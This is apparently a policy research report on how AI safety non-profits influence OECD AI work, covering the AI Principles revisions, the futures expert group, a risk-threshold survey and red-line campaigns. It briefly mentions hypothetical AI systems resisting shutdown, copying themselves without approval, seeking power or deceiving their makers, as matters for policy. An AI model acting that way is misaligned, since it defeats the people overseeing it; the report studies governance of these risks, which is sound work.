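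Hobbs was also a member of the futures group. The OECD's *Hamish Hobbs* profile lists his stakeholder type as "Business", an odd category for an adviser from a philanthropic non-profit. At the September 2023 meeting, he gave part of the Secretariat's presentation, on the desirable and undesirable futures that the group would use to build scenarios. The undesirable futures included a lack of control over high-risk models and a race between countries that weakens safety.

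Hobbs was in a much stronger position than an ordinary expert, because he helped to prepare the material that experts comment on. His choices were limited, since he drew the futures from the highest-rated answers in a survey of the whole group, and the members could challenge them. The arrangement was also public. Still, AI safety organisations would object if an AI company paid for an adviser inside the unit that prepares papers on AI risk, and they should expect the same objection to Longview's role.

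Longview, which also funds CeSIA, has received far larger sums from Open Philanthropy, including almost $16 million in general support in October 2024 (Open Philanthropy). Open Philanthropy therefore funded an adviser's employer and, indirectly, an organisation with a seat in the same expert network. Government delegates who hear similar warnings from Longview, CeSIA and Open Philanthropy should not count them as three fully independent opinions.

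### Does business keep the weight?

A sceptic could say that a seat in an expert group gives the OECD and the expert prestige but changes little else. The OECD can point to a diverse group that includes well-known critics of the AI industry, and those critics can list the OECD on their CVs. Meanwhile, companies have the staff to attend every meeting, answer every consultation and lobby governments at home.

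At the June 2024 meeting, a member of the futures group suggested a wider survey of experts on AI safety, especially in universities and civil society, because people in the private sector "are already regularly consulted for advice". One of the group's three co-chairs, Francesca Rossi, works for IBM. The other two are a professor and a German official, so no non-profit has a co-chair, although the OECD's later terms call for balance.

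Non-profits and universities far outnumber companies in the attendance figures, but attendance is a poor measure of influence. A government that wants to protect its AI industry can argue for it in AIGO or the Plenary without companies having to say anything, and a non-profit's expert has no vote there. Since the drafts and the comments on them are confidential, outsiders cannot compare what companies asked for with what they got.

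One participant argued in June 2024 that big technology companies often promote discussion of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, because it helps them raise money. On that view, safety organisations that warn about such systems may help the companies they hope to restrain. The argument would be stronger if the companies welcomed the rules that usually come with the warnings. But it does explain why some civil society experts may be reluctant to ally with safety organisations.

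### Do insiders soften their demands?

The worry about co-optation is that people who value a seat will avoid saying anything that could lose it for them. The OECD's rules on consensus and yearly renewal give some grounds for this worry, because they encourage experts to be tactful even if nobody threatens them.

The best-documented cases do not fit this worry very well. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and Aguirre attended the futures group's first meeting less than four months later. Segerie became an OECD expert in 2024 and later started a public campaign for binding international limits on AI. Strong public demands evidently did not keep either man out, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were as blunt in the futures group's meetings, which were held under the Chatham House Rule.

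CeSIA adapts how it presents AI risks, preferring failures that researchers have already demonstrated and avoiding theoretical subjects such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. This seems a sensible choice rather than a capitulation, since officials can do more with a demonstrated failure than with a theoretical argument. But subjects without a demonstration, including the loss of control that safety organisations worry about most, could gradually drop out of the discussion.

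The choice of publication may soften a message more than the experts do. At the June 2024 meeting, Rossi presented a proposal to reserve formal OECD publications for subjects with the "full buy-in" of member countries and to use blog posts or working papers for more exploratory ideas. Under this approach, an expert could keep publishing a radical idea for years, but only in formats that commit no government to anything.

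### Why small organisations still go

The reply to all these criticisms is that a small non-profit has few other ways to meet officials from dozens of countries. CeSIA, which had only eight employees and three freelancers in its first year, argues that dealing directly with institutions helps policymakers understand the risks. The futures group's June 2024 meeting, for example, took place straight after two days of AIGO meetings, and AIGO's delegates could stay for it. An expert in Paris that day could speak informally to the officials responsible for AI policy in many countries.

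This kind of access also takes few resources compared with the alternatives, and organisations that have it can still campaign. An organisation that refused to take part would keep its independence, but its place would go to someone else, quite possibly a company, and the Secretariat would write the report anyway.

The results of this access are harder to find. According to Segerie's CV, CeSIA's recommendations for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appear "verbatim in the final draft". CeSIA also counts 11 citations of its work in the final report on the expert consultation for the 2025 AI summit in Paris. For the OECD, the CV lists an expert's title, an article on the blog and the entry for BELLS, but no passage in an OECD report. Confidentiality may explain part of the difference, because the EU published drafts of its code for anyone to compare.

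## The OECD AI Principles: the 2018 expert group and the 2024 revision

Outsiders can trace how the AI Recommendation developed more closely than they can for most OECD texts. The OECD has published the names of the experts who prepared it and the wording before and after each revision. It also explained the 2024 changes in a report to ministers. Anyone can therefore compare what civil society asked for with what governments adopted.

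### Fifty-five members and four meetings

The work began after a G7 meeting in 2016, when Japan encouraged the OECD to study AI and hold events about it, as Karine Perset of the Secretariat recalled in IGF's *OF 39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the transcript of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The events produced fairly broad agreement that governments needed common principles. In May 2018 the DPC agreed to form an expert group to work out what the principles should cover.

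The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It met there again in November, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. The OECD lists 55 participants in the group.

| Delegation | Members |
|---|---|
| 23 governments | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 |
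| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 |
| Internet technical community (ITAC) | 1 |
| Invited individually | 13 |

Governments and the Commission had 60% of the places. The chair, Wonki Min, was a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee that would receive the group's proposal. Some governments sent academics instead of officials. Japan's two members were professors, and New Zealand sent a university lecturer. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also had members, although none of the three countries belonged to the OECD.

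Four members came from civil society: Marc Rotenberg of EPIC and Suso Baleato for CSISAC, and Nicolas Miailhe and Pam Dixon, whose direct invitations as experts doubled civil society's numbers.

The other eleven invited experts were:

- Verity Harding of DeepMind, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Jason Stanley of Element AI, Dudu Mimran of Telekom Innovation Laboratories Israel, and Michel Morvan, who led both a French research institute and the company Cosmo Tech;
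- Urs Gasser and Ryan Budish of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle of MIT, and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA;
- Moez Chakchouk of UNESCO.

None of the 55 clearly represented an AI safety organisation. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2018, but it doesn't count as one because it developed AI models. Miailhe came closest. He later founded AI Safety Connect, but the OECD list describes his AI Initiative only as "civil society".

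Two subgroups did some of the detailed work. One discussed the definition of AI, which later spread further than any other part of the text. Its moderators, a Mexican telecommunications commissioner and a Slovenian AI researcher, both came from government delegations. Boujemaa and an American science official moderated the other subgroup, on the lifecycle of an AI system.

### What civil society asked for

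CSISAC's main demands came from the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 50 non-governmental organisations and 200 experts had endorsed. Rotenberg (2018) presented them in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, at an OECD meeting in Paris on 19 November. He said that many of the guidelines dealt with the familiar goals of fairness, accountability and transparency. Others would go further by stopping organisations from keeping secret profiles of people and requiring them to shut down any AI system that humans could no longer control.

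Rotenberg thought the most important guideline was a ban on "unitary scoring" by governments, where a state gives each person a single score and uses it for many purposes. The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, explains in its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* that competition and regulation might restrain a company's scores, but nothing would counterbalance a government's.

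The same document calls the duty to shut down an uncontrollable system the "ultimate statement of accountability". This concern is close to the main worry of AI safety organisations. Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, raised it at the OECD in 2018, but he gave it only half a sentence in his speech and spent much longer on scoring and surveillance. He spoke there again on 11 March 2019, four days before governments finished the text, and urged the OECD to adopt a bold framework that would protect fundamental rights (EPIC (2019)).

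### What governments adopted in 2019

According to *AI at the OECD*, a presentation by an OECD official (Wyckoff, 2019), the expert group proposed five principles, four recommendations on national policy and one on international co-operation. The adopted Recommendation has the same structure. An earlier plan, shown in slides about the group's work (OECD, 2024), divided the principles into "general" ones, such as transparency, and "operational" ones about matters such as design.

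Accounts of how the OECD used the proposal differ slightly. An OECD meeting paper says the proposal "formed the basis" for the Principles, while the OECD summary of the group's deliberations says only that the work "informed" the draft. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from the Berkman Klein Center, where two of the experts worked, adds that the OECD reviewed the proposals and developed them further. The committee evidently kept the group's structure, but the matching numbers cannot show who settled the wording of any one principle.

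Governments settled the text at a special committee meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Dixon's organisation, the World Privacy Forum, reports in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019) that the Secretariat invited it to the meetings of both the expert group and the committee, and that the committee adopted the text at about 4 pm on 15 March. At least one civil society expert could therefore follow the proposal from the expert group to the governments. Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May.

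In the OECD's 2019 text, the fourth principle, on robustness, security and safety, had three parts. AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". The people and organisations running them should be able to trace the data and decisions behind their outputs. They should also manage risks, including those to privacy and safety, at every phase of a system's life.

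The principle did not cover systems that their operators could no longer control. The closest wording was in the second principle, which mentioned safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", and in the definition of the lifecycle. The definition noted that a decision to retire a system could come at any point while it was operating, but it created no duty to retire one.

The Recommendation includes CSISAC's broader aims, such as fairness, transparency, accountability, human rights and democratic values, but it does not ban unitary scoring or secret profiles. In its announcement of the Principles, CSISAC said that civil society groups had "played a key role" in developing them. These groups did take part throughout, but governments left out the demands that would have been easiest to trace to CSISAC. Many others, including professional computing societies, shared the aims that governments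 adopted, as Rotenberg had pointed out.

### The new definition of an AI system

The OECD Council first revised the Recommendation on 8 November 2023, changing only the definition of an AI system. The 2019 text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Under the new definition, the objectives may be "explicit or implicit", the system "infers, from the input it receives", how to produce its outputs, and the outputs now include "content". The Council also added that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment.

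The word "content" was added because of generative AI. A lawyer might have argued under the old wording that a chatbot writing a poem was not predicting, recommending or deciding anything, but the new wording makes that argument much harder.

AI safety researchers might care more about the change to "objectives", because they worry about systems that pursue goals nobody chose. Read literally, the old definition excluded such systems because it required humans to have defined the objectives. But the OECD describes the change as a clarification. It writes that "a window of opportunity was identified" to update the definition, but doesn't say who identified it or who suggested the words. The DPC and AIGO approved the draft in a joint session on 16 October 2023.

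No evidence shows that any AI safety organisation had a part in this. Anthony Aguirre's 2022 blog post was about a different term, "general-purpose AI".

### Who was behind the 2024 changes

The second revision, on 3 May 2024, was much broader. It started from a five-year review, for which the Secretariat sent AIGO's delegates a questionnaire in December 2023. Countries that had adhered to the Recommendation generally thought the Principles were still relevant, but some found them too general to put into practice.

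Only seven respondents answered a question about the top risks of advanced AI, although 46 countries had adhered to the Principles, so the answers were weak evidence for a worldwide standard. Most respondents chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and most also considered risks to safety major. The priorities they named included aligning the objectives of AI systems with human values, a central aim of AI safety research.

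The report to ministers by the OECD (2024) gives reasons for each proposed change. The table sets out some of them, along with the reasons for the 2023 definition. (NIST is the American standards agency.)

| Change | Reason or source that the OECD gives |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system (2023) | Technical accuracy, generative AI, and alignment with "other international processes" |
| Simpler list of lifecycle phases | Earlier OECD work and NIST's risk framework |
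| Privacy in the heading of the second principle | Priorities of OECD and G7 members, the proposed EU AI Act, and guidance such as NIST's |
| Misinformation and disinformation | Generative AI, and the priorities of adhering countries and the G7 |
| Overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems | Discussions of loss of control, especially at the UK's AI Safety Summit |
| Responsible business conduct | Work of the expert group on AI risk and accountability |

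Only the last of these changes is linked to an expert group. The Future Society and Partnership on AI have both had people in that group, and either might have spoken in favour of the change. But the group had many other members, and business conduct was already an OECD speciality.

### Overriding, repairing and decommissioning

The change closest to the concerns of AI safety organisations is in the fourth principle, which now calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. Governments moved the older passages on traceability and risk management to the fifth principle, on accountability, and added a passage on protecting the integrity of information.

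In its report to ministers, the OECD traces the idea to the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it calls a key topic at Britain's November 2023 summit. The report also mentions the summits then planned in Korea and France. Ministers therefore adopted an instrument that included a concern AI safety organisations had promoted for years. They did so six months after the British summit, which is quick for the OECD.

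However, the report does not name an organisation or government that proposed the language. Three AI safety organisations had people at the first meeting of the AI futures group in July 2023, but the OECD does not cite that group as a reason for the change. A safety organisation may have persuaded a government before the summit or spoken to the Secretariat afterwards. The Secretariat could equally well have taken the subject from the summit's public declaration, which is in the report's bibliography.

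EPIC promoted the duty to shut down uncontrollable systems earlier than most. It did so at the OECD in 2018, and in August 2019 it asked the Council of Europe for the same duty, in comments on a draft recommendation about AI and human rights (EPIC (2019)). These early requests are not evidence that EPIC caused the change, which the OECD made five years later and attributes to the summit in its report.

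The adopted wording is also weaker than what EPIC wanted. The Universal Guidelines require an organisation that loses control of a system to shut it down, whereas the OECD principle requires only that shutdown be possible and gives nobody an explicit duty to do it. The report to ministers had suggested mechanisms to ensure that people could intervene "as needed". The final text adds "safely", which is sensible, but also "as appropriate", which lets a developer argue that a particular system does not need such mechanisms.

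The sentence also does not specify who must provide the mechanisms, whereas the passage on traceability names "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle. The principle sets no test for developers, so a company could comply on paper with an off switch that it had never tried on a system capable of resisting shutdown.

Still, safety organisations can now cite the revised text. A non-profit that wants its government to require shutdown tests can point out that the government has already accepted the need for such mechanisms. Before May 2024, it would have had to rely on the general phrase about unreasonable risk.

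### From the OECD to the G20 and into law

The Principles spread first to the G20, and so reached China, which had no vote on the OECD text. Japan, which hosted the G20 summit in Osaka, had also encouraged the OECD to start work on AI in 2016 and supplied two of the experts. Its support in both organisations probably mattered at least as much to the spread of the Principles as their wording. The G20 principles are not binding, and since they drew on the 2019 text, they could not include the later language on overriding systems.

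The OECD's definition of an AI system has entered binding law. According to the OECD report, both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI use the November 2023 definition. Article 3 of the Act does repeat the OECD's phrases about explicit or implicit objectives and about inferring outputs from input. It also keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD's 2019 wording.

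A definition matters in a law like this because a system that falls outside it is exempt from every obligation that follows. A small change in a non-binding OECD text has therefore reached binding law at least once. This took less than a year, as the EU adopted its Act in 2024.

It is less clear whether the OECD caused the EU to choose these words. Most EU countries belong to the OECD, the Commission takes part in its committees, and both the EU and the Council of Europe were negotiating their texts when the OECD revised its definition. Officials who wanted one definition for all three may have used the OECD as a convenient place to agree on it. Other international processes also influenced the OECD, which replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones partly to match them.

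This may not matter much to an organisation trying to change the law. If governments intended to copy whatever they agreed at the OECD, a word added in October 2023 could have ended up in both the Act and the convention. But the opportunity was brief, and the public learned about the new definition only when it was nearly or completely settled. An organisation could have used this opportunity only if it had someone in AIGO, in an expert group or in close contact with a delegate.

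The language on overriding systems came too late to influence the Council of Europe's convention or the EU's AI Act. The Council's committee finished the convention in mid-March 2024, and the Act was in the last stages of the legislative process when the OECD wrote its report that April. The Act already required human oversight of high-risk systems, so the EU had reached a similar idea without the OECD's new sentence. The OECD reports that the convention does use one small part of the 2024 revision, which ministers had not yet adopted. This is the proposed new description of an AI system's lifecycle, in which "retire/decommission" is the last phase. The description does not oblige anyone to retire a system.

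Elsewhere, the Principles have mostly influenced non-binding texts. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them for their national AI strategies, and Britain and Israel drew on them for principles that regulators apply in their own fields. The OECD also says that the United States and the United Nations use its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle, but this claim covers guidance as well as legislation.

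Each revision thus supports a different half of the argument for taking part. The definition reached binding law, but nothing connects it to an AI safety organisation. The sentence on overriding systems reflects a worry these organisations share, but it has not been traced into a binding law, and the public documents do not show who wrote it.

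## The expert group on AI futures

Safety researchers had little visible influence on the AI Principles, but they were involved in the OECD's work on AI futures before its expert group existed. On 20 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Secretariat brought eleven outside experts together for a closed workshop on future risks from AI. The workshop was part of an OECD initiative on "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks".

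### The workshop before the group

According to the notes the OECD published the following March (OECD, 2023), four of the eleven worked for AI companies: two for DeepMind and one each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Another four came from universities, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other three were from the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Longview Philanthropy. The notes list no trade unionists, privacy campaigners or national officials.

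The experts agreed that AI could come to pose critical and possibly existential risks, and that governments should pay attention to them. They wanted the OECD to help develop good practices for AI safety and to look for money to expand its monitoring of AI risks. They also expected an important milestone when large models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable actions, began to act directly in the world, for instance through the internet, as AI agents now do.

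Agreement was fairly easy in such a group. The OECD called the workshop a first discussion with "experts focused on the long-term risks" and promised to consult more widely. The notes are therefore good evidence of what safety researchers told the OECD, but not of what AI experts in general believed.

Still, these researchers were involved early. In April 2023 Hamish Hobbs, the Longview adviser, moderated a session on possible futures "from global prosperity to catastrophic and existential risk", according to the OECD's *Expert Forum on AI Foresight and Generative AI*. When the expert group on AI futures first met that July, seven of the eleven workshop participants attended. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who had run the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit at the time of the workshop, also attended as an independent expert. The OECD's concept note for the group listed "best practices in AI safety" as a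 subject, much as the workshop had suggested.

This is the strongest evidence so far that safety researchers helped set an OECD agenda. But the interest was mutual, since the Secretariat had already started its initiative on existential risk and chose whom to invite.

### A dispute about AGI

The group's 54 founding experts came from at least 21 countries. Rossi of IBM co-chaired the group with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Michael Schönstein, then at Germany's labour ministry. Government delegates in AIGO had already commented on the group's aims. The expert group's members also included critics of the AI industry who did not share the workshop's priorities.

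The concept note claimed "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reduce its risks well before anyone built it. The OECD's summary of the first meeting describes no such consensus. Members disagreed about whether AGI was possible, whether it could threaten humanity's existence and how much time they should spend on it compared with the harm that narrower systems already cause. They agreed that the group should record its disagreements rather than force a compromise.

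The OECD recorded that AGI came up throughout the group's fifth meeting, in June 2024. Several members wanted a separate project on it. They asked how governments would cope if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, and how people could keep control of it. Others thought AGI already got too much attention, both from people who expected doom and from those who expected utopia. One member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically but language models still make things up.

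Another member proposed ranking the risks by the strength of the evidence for them and starting with the best supported. This is sensible for most policy work but suits a futures group less well, because a risk from systems that nobody has built yet will always have less evidence behind it than a risk from systems in use, even if it would do far more damage. The sceptics had a better point about definitions, since members could not agree on what AGI meant, and it is hard for a government to prepare for something its advisers cannot describe.

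The OECD's remit also limited the discussion. When one member asked for more work on national security, the Secretariat replied that the OECD does not deal with defence, which restricts what it can recommend. The OECD therefore has difficulty addressing some of the dangers that most worry safety organisations, such as military competition over AI.

### Scoring 131 risks, benefits and solutions

The group chose its priorities mainly through a survey of its members, which the Secretariat started in August 2023. The questionnaire had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. The Secretariat took the items from research and earlier events, and members could comment on a draft.

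As the OECD explained at the group's second meeting, members gave each item two scores from 0 to 10. The first was for importance, which combined how large an effect would be with how probable it was. The second was for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years if they had the political will. The two scores put each item in one of four categories:

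| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | Heightened attention needed | Policy opportunities |
| **Low importance** | Not high priority | Nice to haves |

The Secretariat also calculated how widely the scores for each item varied, because an average of 5 could mean that everyone chose about 5 or that half the group chose 0 and the other half 10.

A member who thinks that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, but doubts that governments could prevent it, might give it 9 for importance and 3 for actionability. If her colleagues agree, the risk falls under "heightened attention needed". For the futures on which it based its scenarios, the Secretariat used only items in the top 20% for importance and the top half for actionability. This would have excluded a severe risk that experts considered almost impossible to prevent. Members noticed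 the problem and asked the Secretariat to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority.

The early results favoured safety. Members' answers converged on controlling dangerous models while preventing too much concentration of power. They generally thought a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm, but more controlled release might help. Some members suspected that safety had scored well because it was easy to grasp and people tend to favour what they already know. The group's make-up is an equally plausible explanation, since the Secretariat had recruited a good number of people who worked on AI safety, and a group of 54 labour economists might well have put jobs first.

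In November 2023 members used the scenarios in a joint exercise to look for policies that would lead towards the good futures and away from the bad ones. By June 2024 the list had shrunk slightly, to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The Secretariat cut it to ten of each for a draft report, which members could comment on before AIGO reviewed it.

### The ten priorities

The OECD published the report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, on 14 November 2024. Its priority risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and disinformation, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems and worsening inequality. According to a summary for compliance professionals, DataGuidance's *International*, they also include misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

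Loss of control is not among the examples in the OECD's abstract. In June 2024, while the report was still a draft, Rossi had given loss of control as an example of a subject on which members disagreed, and said the group could explain the different sides to policymakers. Misalignment is a possible cause of losing control, but it also covers much smaller failures, such as a chatbot that flatters its users. Members who doubted that AI could ever escape human control could therefore still agree that misalignment was a priority.

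The OECD mentions clearer liability rules first among the ten policy priorities, followed by "red lines" for AI, investment in AI safety and adequate risk management. The paper's abstract includes no scores, so this order may not be a ranking. Safety organisations had asked for all four, although consumer groups and insurers have their own reasons to want clear liability rules.

According to the 2023 concept note, the final report would include "a set of policy recommendations". The 2024 report instead lists "policy imperatives" and reviews what governments have already done about them. Imperatives sound stronger than recommendations, but these are broad enough to suit governments with quite different policies. For example, governments that support clearer liability rules could still disagree about whether developers should pay for any harm their models cause or only for harm caused by carelessness.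 Safety researchers had helped to get their subjects onto the list, but governments still had to make difficult choices such as this one.

### The consultation on risk thresholds

The group came closest to a specific safety rule in its work on thresholds. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which a developer has to take extra precautions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and 16 AI companies committed to setting thresholds for the risks of advanced AI, but nobody had settled what they should be. Some members of the futures group proposed the subject in June, the public consultation opened on 26 July, and a survey of experts followed in September and October.

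Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported the results of both in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In the survey, experts rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows their average support for each of four types of threshold.

| Type | What defines it | Example | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and which safeguards would be adequate | A model that can help attackers needs stronger security | 1.13 |
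| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | A limit on how much a model may raise the chance of costly cybercrime | 1.07 |
| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | A model copies itself without human approval | 1.01 |
| Training compute threshold | The amount of computation used to train a model | The EU AI Act's limit of 10²⁵ operations | 0.28 |

Experts were lukewarm about thresholds based on computation because computation is only a rough guide to danger. It is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less of it. In the consultation, 26 of the 45 participants said governments should combine these thresholds with other types, and only three thought computation was enough by itself.

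The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to check whether a model had crossed a threshold (1.56), and nearly as strongly that conflicts of interest could affect where thresholds were set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and also opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that included companies, governments, academics and civil society (1.08). If a model crossed a red line, most wanted the company to pause development and deployment (1.27).

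Experts from companies tended to oppose using computation to decide which models need closer scrutiny (−0.17, against 0.79 for everyone else). They were also much less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crossed a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of respondents worked for companies, so their averages come from few people, but the results suggest that companies object more to outside supervision than to thresholds themselves.

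### Who wrote the questions, and who answered

Of the 379 experts invited to take the survey, 166 responded. At a meeting in November 2024, the presenters described all of them as members of the OECD's expert network, but Schuett and colleagues later explained that 111 of the invitations had gone to researchers outside it. Companies, universities, governments and civil society each supplied between a fifth and just over a quarter of respondents. Respondents were less evenly spread by country, since 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France.

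The 54 people who agreed to be named included staff of CeSIA, SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and GovAI. They also included employees of Microsoft, Google and IBM, and people from BIAC and TUAC. Each answer counted once, whether it came from someone at an AI safety organisation or at one of the largest companies in the world.

Safety researchers had more influence over the questions. The lead author, Jonas Schuett of GovAI, wrote the paper with three OECD staff and two researchers at Oxford. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA and Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI gave feedback and support. Participants in the consultation recommended *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, all at GovAI, more often than any other publication. They argued that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capabilities, because limits on risk state directly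 how much risk is too much.

This helps to explain a weakness in the study. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they were. The OECD's invitation, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, was more direct. After describing how difficult it is to identify dangerous systems, it continued, "Risk thresholds can help." Some participants still questioned whether they would. One said of estimates of harm that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

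However, the answers only partly matched what safety organisations wanted. CeSIA had worked with the OECD on numerical risk thresholds, but 32% of answers to the statement that thresholds should be numerical were neutral, the highest share for any statement. The experts were evenly divided on whether a company should automatically have to hold back a model that exceeds a risk threshold.

Karine Perset of the Secretariat presented the survey on 7 February 2025, at a session linked to the AI summit in Paris, as the agenda in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* shows. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the full results that August as a white paper, which did not require governments' approval. The paper gives safety organisations useful figures to quote, but it calls for more research and does not recommend a particular threshold that governments could put into law.

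### What happened to red lines

Before the futures group's report, Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 had proposed five red lines for AI. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its makers about any of these abilities.

On the day the OECD published its report, the futures group discussed taking red lines further. Yuko Harayama, who heads GPAI's expert centre in Tokyo, presented a project for 2025 on red lines in high-risk industries. It would have collected existing limits and worked out which new ones were technically and politically feasible. According to the OECD's summary (2025), one expert called the project timely because the EU's bans on certain uses of AI would take effect in February, but warned that bans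 could also stop useful applications.

The expert was describing a different kind of red line from the ones proposed in Beijing. The EU bans particular uses, such as some forms of social scoring, whereas the scientists wanted to rule out systems with certain abilities or behaviour. A government could support "red lines" as a policy priority and mean only bans on uses. The broad wording probably helped the idea get onto the OECD's list, but it also makes that support less useful to anyone who wants limits on the systems themselves.

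The group did not include the project in its plans. In November, members mostly discussed scenarios, which they considered their particular strength, and by March 2025 the group had chosen to study AI capabilities and AI agents. GPAI's member governments were reviewing the proposals at the same time, so they may have influenced the choice. The summary records no objection to red lines from any government.

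In September 2025 CeSIA, The Future Society and Russell's centre at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Segerie and Russell also argued for red lines on the OECD's blog. Several of the people involved had already contributed to the OECD's work on the subject. Russell co-chaired the futures group, Segerie answered the thresholds survey, and Tereza Zoumpalova, who co-wrote The Future Society's work on red lines, took part in the public consultation.

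The campaigners could point out that an OECD expert group had already named red lines as a priority. But they wanted a binding agreement, which neither the group nor the blog could provide. Their deadline also looked unrealistic after the United States rejected global AI governance in February 2026. The campaign does not seem to have harmed relations with the OECD. In December 2025 The Future Society organised a conference for 140 people in London with the OECD and UNESCO as partners, according to its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026).

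### Scenarios and agents

The group's new plans let members who disagreed about AGI debate the future of AI without first agreeing on a definition. At its seventh meeting, on 17 March 2025, Schönstein proposed four scenarios for AI capabilities: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative one. Experts would collect evidence for and against each, judge how likely it was and consider what it would mean for policy. Members who doubted that AGI was coming could argue for the plateau, and those who expected it soon could argue for the transformative advance.

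Members generally liked the approach but disagreed about its scope, according to OECD (2025). Several thought that a single scale from less to more capable AI left out too much, because the future would also depend on who controlled the best models, how reliable they were and how governments regulated them. Others replied that scenarios with too many variables would be impossible to compare. The proposed compromise was to start with technical capabilities and add the rest later. This would make the scenarios more rigorous, but it would also postpone the questions that matter most to governments deciding what to do.

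The Secretariat originally chose 2035 as the target year. Members thought this was too distant given the speed of progress and agreed to look at earlier dates as well, such as 2027 and 2030.

The work on agents began with a presentation by Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic, who showed how the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help congressional staff analyse laws and draft emails. Rossi then described the risks, including systems whose parts interact in ways that users do not fully control. Members worried about errors building up over many steps and about who would be liable for an agent that ignored its instructions. They also questioned whether "agentic AI" was a coherent category. Inviting Anthropic made sense because it had a working system to show, but it also meant that a developer gave members their first demonstration of the technology whose risks they were about to assess.

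The OECD's list of the group's meeting summaries ends with the seventh official meeting, but members have contributed to at least one later publication. That paper, which draws on the OECD's trial indicators of AI capabilities, probably grew out of the work on scenarios. It thanks the futures group for its comments and the Strategic Foresight Unit for its support. It also thanks the delegations of nine countries, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, for their insights, so some governments had engaged with the details.

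Governments had already used the group's earlier scenarios at least once. Schönstein told members in November 2024 that the scenarios had been a "key input" to an OECD Global Strategy Group meeting on the future of global AI governance. The Global Strategy Group brings together senior officials from member countries to discuss long-term trends, a better audience than most safety organisations could reach on their own. But the meeting was for discussion, not for adopting policy, and the summaries of the futures group's meetings don't mention any government that has since cited the futures group's work in a law or national strategy.

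## AI incidents and company reporting

The futures group mostly gave governments priorities and scenarios to discuss. The expert group on AI incidents, which the OECD formally set up in January 2023, had more practical tasks: to help define an AI incident, design a common reporting form and guide a public monitor of incidents in the news. Some non-profits already kept records of AI incidents that the OECD could use. An AI safety organisation also helped develop a separate tool for the G7 that companies use to report how they manage AI risks.

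### Non-profits in the incidents group

The group meets by video every four to five weeks, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Incidents*. Its co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the White House and Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, and none represented civil society.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) thanks 43 people associated with the group. Four came from AI safety organisations: Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of the Future of Life Institute, and Nicolas Miailhe, Nicolas Moës and Yolanda Lannquist of The Future Society. Gutierrez, Miailhe and Moës were also among the 44 delegates and experts whom Perset and colleagues thank for help with the reporting framework. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, who also represented CSISAC, contributed to both papers.

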